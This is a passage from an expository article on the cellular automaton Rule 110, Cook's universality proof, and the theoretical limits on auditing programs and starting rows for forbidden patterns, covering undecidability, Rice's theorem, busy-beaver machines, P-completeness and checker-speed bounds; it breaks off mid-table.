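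The first complete design, from February 1994, contained a parity error. An ossifier can turn an Ē into a C₂ in three ways. One is plainly unsuitable, and another looks usable but fails because the equation that lets invisibles pass through the ossifiers after a rejection has an odd number on one side and an even number on the other. Changing the length of the rejected appendant changes the total only by even amounts, so no length can fix the mismatch. Cook found and fixed the problem within weeks. The equation contains values from nearly every part of the machine, which may be why he missed the error while designing the parts one at a time.

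Wolfram writes in his book that Cook corrected some mistakes in 1998. Cook says this is wrong and that the basic construction was complete in 1994, with many of the spacings left open. He says he chose one compact set of spacings in 1998 for a program that generates starting rows, then standardised the measurements in 1999 while writing the paper. The theorem does not depend on who is right, because Richard's proof and the working simulations both came later.

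In 2025, Cotler and colleagues found another problem in Cook's 2009 recipe, which uses a special short leader for an empty appendant. Their simulations went wrong when two empty appendants in a row put two of these leaders side by side, so they had to add a second kind of short leader. This affects almost any program that follows the recipe. For a Turing machine with two states and two tape symbols, for example, the last 108 of the 144 appendants are empty. Cook had reported that simulations of the construction seemed to run without problems, so the fault may be in the printed recipe rather than in the program he used.

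Cook thought his method of adding up distances would be a good starting point for a proof that a computer could check in full. Simulations had already tested most of the simpler spacing claims, he wrote, but the general claims cover infinitely many cases, so no number of successful runs can prove them.

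## Questions about Rule 110 that no inspection can settle

Cook's construction makes it possible to prove a limit on any auditor of Rule 110. Let the forbidden pattern be 01101001101000, the block that first appears when an ossifier hits the tape of a halted computation. Suppose that somebody had an auditing program, A, that always finishes and correctly reports "safe" or "unsafe" for every starting row. That person could then find out whether any Turing machine M halts on any tape:

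1. Translate M and its tape into a starting row with Cook's algorithm, which is mechanical and always finishes.
2. Give the row to A.
3. If A reports "unsafe", the block appears at some step, so M halts. If A reports "safe", the block never appears, so M runs forever.

These steps would solve the halting problem, so A cannot exist. The argument applies however A works, whether it simulates the row, tracks its gliders, searches for proofs or uses a method nobody has thought of yet. More information about the rule table would not help either, because A already has the whole table.

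Giving A the two infinite sides of the row in advance would not help. If M is a universal Turing machine, the sides are the same for every tape. The tape can describe any Turing machine, so questions about M alone are as hard as the halting problem for all Turing machines.

### One row and infinitely many rows

Undecidability applies to the whole family of questions, one for each starting row. Any single question has a definite answer, and a trivial program gives it. That program either always prints "safe" or always prints "unsafe", and the difficulty is knowing which. A table of answers would likewise cover any finite list of rows. When there are infinitely many rows, no finite table can list every answer, so a single method has to work for all of them.

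The theorem therefore does not show that any particular row is impossible to settle, and many rows may be easy. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions for a small register machine, a simple computer that stores a few whole numbers. The methods used give a verdict only when there is a proof. They settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. Such short programs have little room for a hard problem, so the figure is weak evidence about longer programs written to defeat an auditor.

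### Which starting rows a certificate covers

An auditor cannot certify Rule 110 as free of the forbidden pattern 01101001101000 for every starting row, because some starting rows already contain it. Excluding those rows does not help, since a row translated from a machine that halts produces the pattern later. The rule table does exclude some other patterns forever.

A useful certificate must therefore cover the rule together with a class of starting rows. Plain ether is an easy case, because each update only shifts it. Any 14 neighbouring cells in it contain exactly eight 1s, so the forbidden pattern, which has 14 cells and only six 1s, can never appear.

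At the other extreme, the class of all rows that Cook's algorithm can produce is too varied for any algorithm to sort into safe and unsafe. In practice, an auditor needs a class wide enough to include the rows the system will start from, but narrow enough to allow a proof.

### Why watching can confirm only one of the answers

The certificate for an unsafe run consists of two numbers, the step at which the forbidden pattern appears and its position in the row. An auditor checks it by running the rule for that many steps and looking for the pattern at that position. A run has a certificate exactly when it is unsafe, so an auditor can confirm that any unsafe run is unsafe, though finding the certificate may take a very long time.

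A finite check cannot confirm safety in every case. Suppose every safe run, and no unsafe run, had a certificate that a program could check in finite time. An auditor could then alternate between computing one more row to look for the pattern that makes a run unsafe and testing one more candidate certificate. For every starting row, one of these searches would eventually succeed, so the auditor would always reach the correct verdict, which is impossible.

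Some safe runs have certificates, as the ether example shows, but no reliable system of certificates can cover them all. Pérez-Acle notes that every such system misses infinitely many safe cases. If it missed only finitely many, somebody could complete the system by adding a list of them.

We can also construct a safe program that a given system fails to certify. Let V be a program that checks certificates and never accepts one for an unsafe program. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text, so we can write a program q that searches all possible certificates for its own safety and performs the forbidden action if V accepts one. V would then have certified an unsafe program, which it never does. So the search goes on forever, and q is safe but has no certificate that V accepts.

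The program q is longer than V by a roughly fixed amount, however long V is. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and q was 938 to 949 characters longer than the checker each time. The same method works for Rule 110 if q searches for a certificate of its own starting row and halts when it finds one.

The argument just given proves that q is safe if V is reliable. A stronger checker could therefore assume that V is reliable and certify q, but it would fail to certify a new program built in the same way from the checker's own code.

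### Secrets and unanswered requests

Pérez-Acle's first theorem compares safety with two other requirements an inspector might check, confidentiality and response. Confidentiality means the program publishes the same sequence whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. Response means the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
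|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

The proof places an arbitrary machine M inside a program, so that confirming a fact about the program would also confirm that M never halts. No system of evidence can confirm this for every machine that never halts. In the case of confidentiality, the program runs M and publishes a secret bit if M halts. It keeps the secret only if M runs forever, so there is no general way to confirm that programs keep secrets.

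A second program publishes 0 immediately if the secret bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it runs M first and publishes 0 only if M halts. If M never halts, the program publishes 0 only when the bit is 0, so its output leaks the bit. An observer still waiting for the 0 cannot tell whether it is late or will never come, so there is no general way to confirm leaks either. This result depends on Pérez-Acle's definition of a leak, which excludes differences in how long the program takes to publish.

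For the response property, one program takes a number n and runs M for n steps. If M has not halted by then, the program answers. Otherwise, the program loops forever, so it answers every input only if M never halts. A second program ignores its input, runs M and answers when M halts, so it fails to answer only if M never halts.

Rule 110 has questions of this kind too. Suppose we translate one Turing machine, with the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, into an endless list of starting rows, and ask whether every row eventually produces the halting block. Watching can confirm that a given row produces the block, but not that every row does, or that a particular row never will, since the block may still appear later. Again, no other kind of evidence can confirm either of these in every case where it is true.

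### Rice's theorem

The logician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses a silent program, which runs forever without output. Suppose it lacks the property, and let q be some program that has it. For any machine M, we can write a program that first runs M without producing output and then, if M halts, behaves like q. This program has the property if M halts and lacks it if M runs forever, so an algorithm for the property would solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property instead, the same argument works with a program q that lacks it.

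Rice's theorem leaves open whether evidence can confirm one of the two answers, either that a program follows a rule or that it breaks it. Pérez-Acle shows that for any rule about visible behaviour, no system of evidence can confirm every program on the same side of the rule as the silent program. The silent program performs no forbidden action, reveals no secret and answers no request, so evidence cannot confirm all safe programs, all confidential ones or all unresponsive ones. More generally, evidence can confirm every member of a category only if each member has a finite record of visible events that proves it belongs.

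Rice's theorem concerns programs, and in Rule 110 the programs are in the starting rows, not the rule table. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning important facts about a rule table by studying it. Cook proved one such fact, that Rule 110 is universal. There are only 256 elementary rules, so any yes-or-no question about them has a correct table of 256 answers, although completing that table may take a great deal of work.

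The theorem also does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or the number of steps the program takes. Whether a forbidden pattern appears is a fact about the run rather than about which outputs the program gives for which inputs, so the direct reduction from halting is the better basis for the result about audits. Carney mentions that Delvenne and Blondel used tiling problems to prove an analogue of Rice's theorem for dynamical systems, which change over time according to a fixed rule.

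Questions about the rules themselves can become undecidable if the rules have no size limit. Robert Berger, whose work Carney describes, studied whether copies of a finite set of square tiles with coloured edges could cover an infinite plane with all the edges matching. Any Turing machine can be turned into a set of tiles that covers the plane if and only if the machine never halts. The tiles are the rules of this system and also contain the program, so no general method of inspecting the rules can determine whether a set of tiles covers the plane.

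### A row that tests Goldbach's conjecture

Auditors today also cannot determine whether a single starting row is safe if the answer depends on an unsolved problem. In 1742 Christian Goldbach proposed in a letter to Leonhard Euler that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds an even number that is not such a sum. The program can be written as a Turing machine that halts at the first counterexample, and that machine can be translated into a starting row of Rule 110. The forbidden block appears in the run if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

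An auditor can understand this program completely and still not know whether the row is safe. Running it has not settled the question either, because nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle's version checked one even number at each step and passed every test up to a million steps. A similar program, which searched for a square number of at least a million, failed at step 1,001.

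The conjecture was still open in early December 2026, but examples like this can go out of date quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The Riemann hypothesis could also have served as the example until that day, because it has an equivalent form that a program can test one whole number at a time, but the corresponding row is now known to be safe.

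AI has also settled a weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture, in which the two numbers need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Primes qualify, but so do 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. In September, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved this form and that the proof checker Lean had verified the proof. In 2024, Alexander Mangerel had proved it only for sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The new proof made it possible to certify a row that searches for a counterexample to the weaker form. The certificate came from number theory, since the rule table was already known.

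Pérez-Acle also suggests the Collatz conjecture, the claim that every sequence in the 3x + 1 problem reaches 1, but it cannot replace Goldbach's in this example. A counterexample might be a number whose sequence keeps growing forever. A program that tested the numbers in turn would get stuck on that number without ever identifying it as a counterexample, so the program would be safe even though the conjecture was false. The Collatz conjecture fits the response requirement better, because it is true if and only if every input gets an answer from a program that runs the sequence and answers on reaching 1.

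A proof also certifies only the statement given to the checker. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. It tests whether a difference is zero, but uses a form of subtraction that turns negative results into zero. The primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 because 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six checking programs accepted the proof, yet the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 even numbers tested. An auditor who read only the proof's title would have cleared the Goldbach row by mistake.

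### Tiny machines on a blank tape

Unresolved cases also occur among machines that nobody designed to be difficult. Researchers on the "busy beaver" problem take every Turing machine with a given number of states, start each on a blank tape, and ask how long one can run and still halt. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* recounts how an online community established in 2024 that the answer for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps. Any such machine still running after that many steps will therefore never halt.

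For six states the answer is unknown. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, which the community maintains, 1,303 machines remained unresolved on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one. The best-known of them is Antihydra, whose complete table has twelve entries:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move right, stay in A |
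| B | Write 0, move left, go to C | Write 1, move left, go to E |
| C | Write 1, move left, go to D | Write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 0, move left, go to B |
| E | Write 1, move left, go to F | Write 1, move right, stay in E |
| F | Halt | Write 0, move right, go to A |

Researchers know what Antihydra does. After some opening steps, it starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It also keeps a counter that starts at zero, goes up by 2 after each even number and goes down by 1 after each odd one. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, which take the counter to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7. The machine halts if the counter would ever fall below zero.

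If even and odd numbers are about equally common, the counter gains half a point per step on average and soon rises too far to come back down. The wiki calls such machines "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". Nobody has proved that the even and odd numbers stay balanced enough, so this short explanation does not certify that Antihydra runs forever. Cook's method would turn Antihydra into a cyclic tag system with 384 appendants, and then into a starting row of Rule 110 whose safety is also unresolved.

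A long run without halting is weak evidence that a machine never halts. The community has simulated every unresolved six-state machine for at least ten trillion steps, but the six-state machine with the longest known run halts only after more steps than a power tower of eleven million tens.

A machine can have even fewer states if it has more symbols. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(2,5)* describes Hydra, which has two states and five symbols. Whether it halts is a similar open problem. Researchers might answer any of these questions at any time. In February 2026 alone, they proved that two other machines of Hydra's size never halt, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026).

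More work within the usual axioms cannot settle whether some larger machines halt. In October 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, drew attention to a machine with 230 states that halts if and only if ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, is inconsistent. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever but ZFC cannot prove that it does. With two tape symbols, a machine of this size becomes a cyclic tag system with 14,736 appendants. An auditor who accepts only ZFC proofs could never clear the resulting row of Rule 110, even though it would be safe.

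A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine for another set theory, New Foundations, that a contributor had found with ChatGPT's help. An auditor can settle the ZFC row by adopting a stronger axiom that implies ZFC is consistent, but the stronger theory has its own machine. The bbchallenge wiki reports a 493-state machine for ZFC plus an axiom about very large infinite sets called subtle cardinals.

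## Time limits and finite machines

The undecidable questions about Rule 110 all involve an infinite row and an endless run. Real machines are finite, and for a finite machine there is always a method that gives the right answer, so undecidability does not prevent an audit. The remaining difficulty is how long the method takes.

### A ring of cells

Joining the ends of a row of n cells into a ring gives Rule 110 a finite memory. The last cell becomes the left neighbour of the first, and the ring has 2ⁿ possible rows. Each row determines the next, so the run must return to an earlier row within 2ⁿ steps, and from then on it repeats.

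On a ring of four cells, for example, 0001 turns into 0011, then 0111, then 1101, and then 0111 again. The run alternates between 0111 and 1101 forever. An auditor who has worked out these four steps can certify that 1111 will never appear.

The same method works for every ring of n cells. The auditor runs the rule for 2ⁿ steps, and if the forbidden pattern has not appeared by then, it never will. This requires storing only the current row and a counter, but it can take a very long time. A ring of 20 cells has 1,048,576 possible rows, which a laptop can handle easily. A ring of 300 cells can store fewer than forty characters of ordinary text, but it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible rows. A machine that had computed a billion billion rows per second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10³⁵ by now.

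Many runs repeat much sooner. On a ring of 14 cells, the ether returns to its starting row after seven steps, although there are 16,384 possible rows. Cook's construction does not show how hard the other cases can be to audit, because it needs an endless supply of leaders and a ring can hold only a finite number. The evidence that finite audits can be hard comes from other results.

### Checking every starting row

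An auditor might want a certificate that covers every starting row, but only for the first t steps. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so information travels at most one cell per step. A block of w cells after t steps therefore depends on w + 2t cells of the starting row, which gives 2^(w + 2t) cases to check.

Checking for a pattern of one cell after one step involves three starting cells and eight cases, which make up the rule table itself. Checking for a forbidden pattern of 14 cells after ten steps involves 34 starting cells and about 17 billion cases, which a computer can still manage. After 100 steps, the same check involves 214 starting cells and about 2.6 × 10⁶⁴ cases.

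Checking a single known starting row takes much less computation. The auditor needs only the cells that can affect the block, which takes t(w + t − 1) updates, or 11,300 for the same 14 cells after 100 steps. Checking every starting row takes so much computation because there are so many rows, not because the run is long. Trying them one by one soon becomes infeasible, but an argument from the rule table can sometimes cover all of them at once.

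### Rules with a shortcut

Even for one known row, the work grows roughly as t², so the auditor would like to skip ahead. Some rules allow this. Rule 102 differs from Rule 110 in only one line of the table, where 011 gives 0 instead of 1. As a result, each cell's new value under Rule 102 is the sum of its old value and its right neighbour's, with 1 + 1 counted as 0.

Suppose three neighbouring cells hold a, b and c. After one step of Rule 102, the first two hold a + b and b + c. After two steps, the first holds a + b + b + c, which is a + c because b + b is 0. The same cancellation works for leaps of 4, 8, 16 and every higher power of two, so each leap needs only two cells. To go 1,000 steps ahead, the auditor combines leaps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8. The cell's value is then the sum of 64 cells of the starting row, whereas simulating every step takes 500,500 updates.

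A theorem by Neary and Woods makes it unlikely that Rule 110 has a comparable shortcut. The theorem concerns two classes of problems, P and NC. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NC contains those that a polynomial number of processors working in parallel can solve in polylogarithmic time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size. For example, processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

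Every problem in NC is also in P, but most researchers believe that some problems in P are not in NC. The best candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if many processors working in parallel can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

Neary and Woods proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. The problem is in P because simulation takes only about t² updates. Every other problem in P can be translated into it, because the conversion through cyclic tag systems turns a polynomial-time Turing machine and its input into a starting row from which the answer appears after a polynomial number of steps. The older conversion would not have been enough, since it could have made t exponentially large.

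This does not depend on the row being infinite, because only a finite stretch of the row can affect a cell within t steps. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) notes that prediction is also P-complete for tiny Turing machines that simulate Rule 110, even with bounded starting conditions.

### What P-completeness leaves open

*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that, unless P = NC, nobody can predict Rule 110 in polylogarithmic time, even with a polynomial amount of parallel hardware. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a method that took time proportional to the square of the logarithm would need around 400 rounds to predict a million steps. P-completeness makes speedups of this size unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller ones.

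Some smaller shortcuts exist. A block of 15 cells determines its middle five cells after five steps, so an auditor can prepare a table of all 32,768 blocks and then advance five steps with each lookup, without computing the four rows in between. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* claims that one has to go through Rule 110's rows in sequence, which is therefore too strong if taken literally. But the table grows quickly, and one for advancing 20 steps at a time would need about 10¹⁸ entries.

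A program can also build its table as it runs. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes Hashlife, an algorithm for the two-dimensional automaton Game of Life. Hashlife stores blocks of cells together with their futures and reuses them whenever the same block recurs. A similar program for Rule 110 should do well on rows that consist mostly of ether, where the same block recurs often.

The assumption that P and NC differ has not been proved or, as far as is known, refuted. Widespread belief in such an assumption is weaker support than it was a year ago. In November, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how much time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. The refutation lowered his confidence in the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP from 97% to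 95%, and a proof of a related algebraic conjecture raised it to 96%. P ≠ NP means that a computer cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes the question as open and advises readers not to expect an answer from AI soon. Resolving P versus NP would not by itself settle whether P and NC differ.

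### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram has long defended a broader claim, which he calls computational irreducibility. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that for many systems one cannot "jump ahead" to a later state, because finding it takes an irreducible amount of computational work. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of the same sophistication, so no predictor can systematically outdo the system it predicts.

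The principle is an unproven hypothesis. Wolfram also writes in *A New Kind of Science* that he "strongly" suspects every class 4 automaton is universal. Rule 110 has been proved universal, but the general claim is a conjecture. Even if it is true, it does not establish irreducibility.

Irreducibility is hard to define precisely. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, points out that "there is no formula for step n" means little until somebody specifies which operations a formula may use. Requiring a predictor to compute every earlier state does not work either, because it could avoid the requirement by computing slightly altered versions of those states, without saving any effort. The five-step table is a mild case of this. It skips four rows out of five, but anyone can recover them with little computation from the rows it computes.

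Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, defined irreducibility in a way that allows for such variations. Roughly, a function f is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) must pass through intermediate results from which f(1), f(2) and so on follow with little extra work. They proved that no program can compute an irreducible function faster than the most efficient program that also lists all the earlier values. Zwirn adds that no one has yet shown that Rule 110 is irreducible in this sense, so the theorem does not yet apply to it.

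P-completeness cannot fill this gap, because it concerns all starting rows together. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) explains that ordinary complexity theory measures how running time grows with input length, whereas Wolfram's question also applies to one run from a fixed start. Even if P ≠ NC, the run of Rule 110 that begins with a single 1 could still have a shortcut.

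Wolfram himself has treated such questions as open. According to Silicon UK's *stephen wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest*, he offered $10,000 for determining whether computing the nth cell in Rule 30's centre column takes at least on the order of n steps. Direct simulation takes on the order of n² updates, so even a positive answer would not rule out a much faster method.

Wolfram has proved minimum running times within very small classes of programs. In Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, he ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols. Eight of the functions they compute take at least about 2n² steps on any of these machines, for inputs of n binary digits. A larger machine might be faster, and for any finite list of inputs it could store the answers in a table.

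His evidence from machine learning is weaker. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It predicted the simple stretches correctly, but usually got the complicated ones only roughly right. This could be because there is no shortcut, or because this particular network failed to learn one.

A safety audit rarely requires predicting a system's whole future, so irreducibility would matter less to an auditor than it might seem. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of predictable behaviour. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* gives the example of a three-colour automaton that is supposed to turn a block of n cells into one of 2n. The inside of the pattern looks random, and the time the pattern takes to settle fluctuates unpredictably, but its outer layer can only stay where it is or move left. Wolfram uses this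 and a fact about the inside to show that the pattern always settles and that the automaton doubles every block correctly.

### Asking the checker and doing the opposite

Pérez-Acle proved a limit on checking speed that does not depend on P ≠ NC. Suppose an auditor only wants to know whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps. The auditor can find out by running the program for T steps, but might hope to find out much sooner by reading the code.

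Let C be a checker that always finishes and is never wrong. One can then write a program d, which contains a copy of C and works as follows:

1. It runs C on d's own text, with the time limit T.
2. If C's verdict is "safe", d performs the forbidden action.
3. If C's verdict is "unsafe", d does nothing.

If C finished early enough for d to act within the limit, its verdict would be wrong either way. Since C is never wrong, it must take so long that d has almost no time left. On a standard model of a computer, the bound is

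c(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where t is the time C takes on d, ℓ is the length of the input to C, c is the slowdown from running C inside another program, and c₀ is a constant. The length ℓ grows only with the number of digits in T, so t has to grow in proportion to T. Raising the limit from a thousand steps to a million makes d about ten binary digits longer but makes C's task about a thousand times longer.

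The theorem also applies to machines with finite memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it has not performed the forbidden action within 2ᵐ steps, it never will. A checker that is always right about such programs must take on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some program whose text is only about m bits long. It also needs more than roughly m bits of memory, so a small checker cannot be right about every program much larger than itself.

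A weaker form of the result holds for Rule 110 on an infinite row. Converting a Turing machine to Rule 110 slows the computation by a polynomial factor, so the checker's time must grow at least as fast as some fixed root of T, rather than T itself. This bound is still exponential in the number of digits in T.

Pérez-Acle then built a version of the program d for each of eight checkers and tried eight time limits, T, from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran the program for the full limit and was right every time. Another ran it for only half the limit. With T = 1,024, it gave its verdict after 513 steps, and d performed the forbidden action at step 515. The other six included one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that flipped a coin. All seven faster checkers were wrong about their own version of d at every limit.

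In the worst case, therefore, a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than a sandbox, which runs the program in isolation and blocks the forbidden action. The theorem does not cover checkers that sometimes decline to answer, nor does it limit a checker's average speed.

### Two million random programs

To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a register machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, though longer tests quickly reduced the errors:

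| Length of test | Unsafe programs that the test missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 16 steps | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 steps | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 steps | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 steps or more | None |

Most unsafe programs performed their first forbidden action within a few steps. At every length, the median was between step 2 and step 6, and the slowest program in the sample took 123 steps.

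Longer tests did not help in the same way with the confidentiality requirement. Tests of every length wrongly rejected a small share of compliant programs, up to 0.37% at some lengths. The longest tests rejected more than 5,400 programs. These all published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one output was longer than the other, and the test counted the difference as a leak. The time limit had therefore replaced the original requirement with a different one, that the two outputs match when the test stops.

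Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle to safety checking is "adversarial, not typical", but warns that programs drawn in another way would give different rates. For an auditor, a program's origin therefore matters as much as its length. If programs came from a random generator like this one, a test of 128 steps would be a sensible precaution, and it would be unreasonable to reject them all because of a theorem about the worst case. But people write programs for a purpose, with timers, loops and long calculations, so a harmful action may come late even if nobody intended to deceive.

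A program can fail late even if no adversary designed it to. Wolfram searched for small Turing machines that add 1 to a number, and found a four-state machine that gave the right answer for every number up to 62 but turned 63 into 72. For machines with two, three and four states, the latest first errors came at 3, 15 and 63. Such machines are very rare, but someone who generates many programs and keeps those that pass the tests will also keep every one whose first error lies beyond the last test.

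To get a harmful program past an auditor's fixed-length test, an author only has to make the program wait until the test is over. A checker that reads the code may notice a simple countdown, but an author who knows how the checker works can use Pérez-Acle's construction against it. A low error rate on random programs therefore doesn't show that the checker will catch this author's program. The auditor must either take about the whole time limit to check a program or refuse some programs without knowing whether they are safe.

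## What the rule table does prove

The limits on auditing Rule 110 apply to methods that must handle every program encoded in a starting row. Other questions are much easier, because a few lines of the rule table answer them for every starting row and every later step.

### A block that never appears

After the starting row, no row of Rule 110 contains the block 01010. To prove this, suppose that some later row did contain it. Each new cell depends on three cells of the row before, so the five cells of the block depend on seven, which we can call a, b, c, d, e, f and g. The middle 0 comes from c, d and e. Only three patterns give 0, and each leads to a contradiction:

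- If cde is 111, the 1 to the left of the middle comes from b11, so b must be 0. The first 0 of the block then comes from a01, but 001 and 101 both give 1.
- If cde is 100, the 1 to the right of the middle comes from 00f, so f must be 1. The last 0 of the block then comes from 01g, but 010 and 011 both give 1.
- If cde is 000, the 1 to the left of the middle comes from b00, but 000 and 100 both give 0.

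The pattern 01010 has no predecessor, meaning that no arrangement of cells turns into it. It can occur in a starting row but never in a later one. Checking a single step is enough to prove this, because every later row is produced from the row before it in one step.

If 01010 is the forbidden pattern, the audit is therefore easy for every starting row, including those that Cook's algorithm produces. The auditor checks the finite description of the starting row for the block. If the block is absent there, it never appears later in the run. This holds even though Rule 110 is universal, because no program can make the rule produce a block that the table excludes.

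### Blank cells on the right

The rule table also guarantees that the right-hand edge of a pattern surrounded by 0s never moves. Because 100 and 000 both give 0, the cells beyond the rightmost 1 stay 0 at every step. The left edge moves one cell left at every step because 001 gives 1, so a single 1 grows into a pattern t + 1 cells wide after t steps.

This guarantee does not apply to the ether, the repeating background of Cook's construction. The proof needs a region without any 1s, but every block of ether contains some, so there is no rightmost 1. The A glider moves steadily to the right through the ether.

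Things can pass to the right through the ether because a cell's left neighbour matters only when the cell and its right neighbour are both 1, and every block of ether contains several such pairs. Blank cells contain none, so nothing can pass through them to the right. An inspector who had tested Rule 110 only on finite patterns might have concluded that it never carries anything to the right. The proof prevents this mistake by stating the condition on which the guarantee depends.

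### How far a change can spread

Under any of the 256 elementary rules, a change to a row can spread by at most one cell per step.

The speed limit gives guarantees that hold for a fixed time. Suppose a row contains plain ether for 1,000 cells on either side of a certain cell, and the auditor knows nothing about what lies beyond. The auditor can still be sure that the cell will follow the ether's seven-step cycle for the first 1,000 steps, but not after that.

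For changes that move to the right, the table of Rule 110 gives a stricter limit of two cells in any three steps. To see why, compare two runs whose starting rows differ in one cell, and call the rightmost cell where the runs currently differ the front. Let p, q, r and s be the next four cells to its right, which are the same in both runs. Three moves to the right in a row are impossible:

1. The front moves to p only if p and q are both 1.
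2. It moves on to q at the next step only if q and r are both 1 by then. The new q comes from 11r, so r must have been 0. The new r comes from 10s, so s must have been 1.
3. The new s comes from 01 and one more cell, so it is 1 as well. Now q, r and s are all 1, and the next step turns r into 0. The front can move on to r only if r is 1, so it has to wait.

The A glider travels at exactly this speed, so the limit cannot be any lower. *Determining a regular language by glider-based structures* (Juárez Martínez, McIntosh and colleagues, 2006) gives the same maximum for gliders in the ether. The argument from the rule table extends it to every background.

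The stricter limit saves an auditor some work in checking every starting row. A block of 14 cells after 100 steps depends on 181 cells of the starting row instead of 214, which cuts the number of cases by a factor of more than eight billion. About 3 × 10⁵⁴ cases remain, far too many to try one by one.

### Invariants and long-run questions

An auditor can also ask whether the block 01101001101000, which signals halting in Cook's construction, ever appears. The rule table excludes 01010 but not this block, since the 16 cells 0001110001110000 turn into it in one step. Whether it appears depends on the starting row, and no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting row.

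A property is an invariant if every row that has it is followed by a row that also has it. One check of the rule proves that an invariant holds for all time, provided that the starting row has it. "All the cells to the right of this point are 0" and "the row does not contain 01010" are both invariants of Rule 110. "The row does not contain 01101001101000" is not, because the block can appear in the row after one that lacks it.

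An auditor might try to repair this property by also excluding whatever leads to the halting block. Every predecessor of the halting block contains the 15-cell block 001110001110000, so the auditor could add that block to the list of excluded blocks, then the blocks that lead to it, and so on. After k rounds, a row that contains none of the listed blocks cannot produce the halting block within k steps. If a round ever added nothing new, the list would give an invariant that covers every safe row. The process ends immediately for 01010, because nothing leads to it, but it never ends for the halting block, because Cook's rows can contain programs that run for any length of time before they halt.

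Whether this block will ever appear is therefore a long-run question, and no fixed number of steps is enough to answer it for all rows. For a particular row, the auditor may still find a stricter invariant that answers it, such as the number of 1s in any 14 neighbouring cells of plain ether.

Some safe rows have no invariant that consists of a finite list of excluded blocks. A program can check whether the rule preserves such a list, so the list would certify that the row is safe. If every safe row had one, the lists would be a reliable system of certificates covering every safe row, and no such system exists.

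### Questions that an algorithm can answer for every rule

Some questions concern the rule itself rather than a particular starting row. One is whether every row has a predecessor. Another is whether every row has exactly one predecessor, which would make the rule reversible and let one run the automaton backwards. Amoroso and Patt showed in 1972 that algorithms can answer both questions for any one-dimensional automaton, as Finkel recounts in *On Decidability Properties of One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (2009).

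To test for predecessors, a program can read a block from left to right and keep a list of what the last two cells of a predecessor could be. This is what happens with 01010:

| Cell just read | Possible last two cells of a predecessor |
|---|---|
| None yet | 00, 01, 10 or 11 |
| 0 | 00 or 11 |
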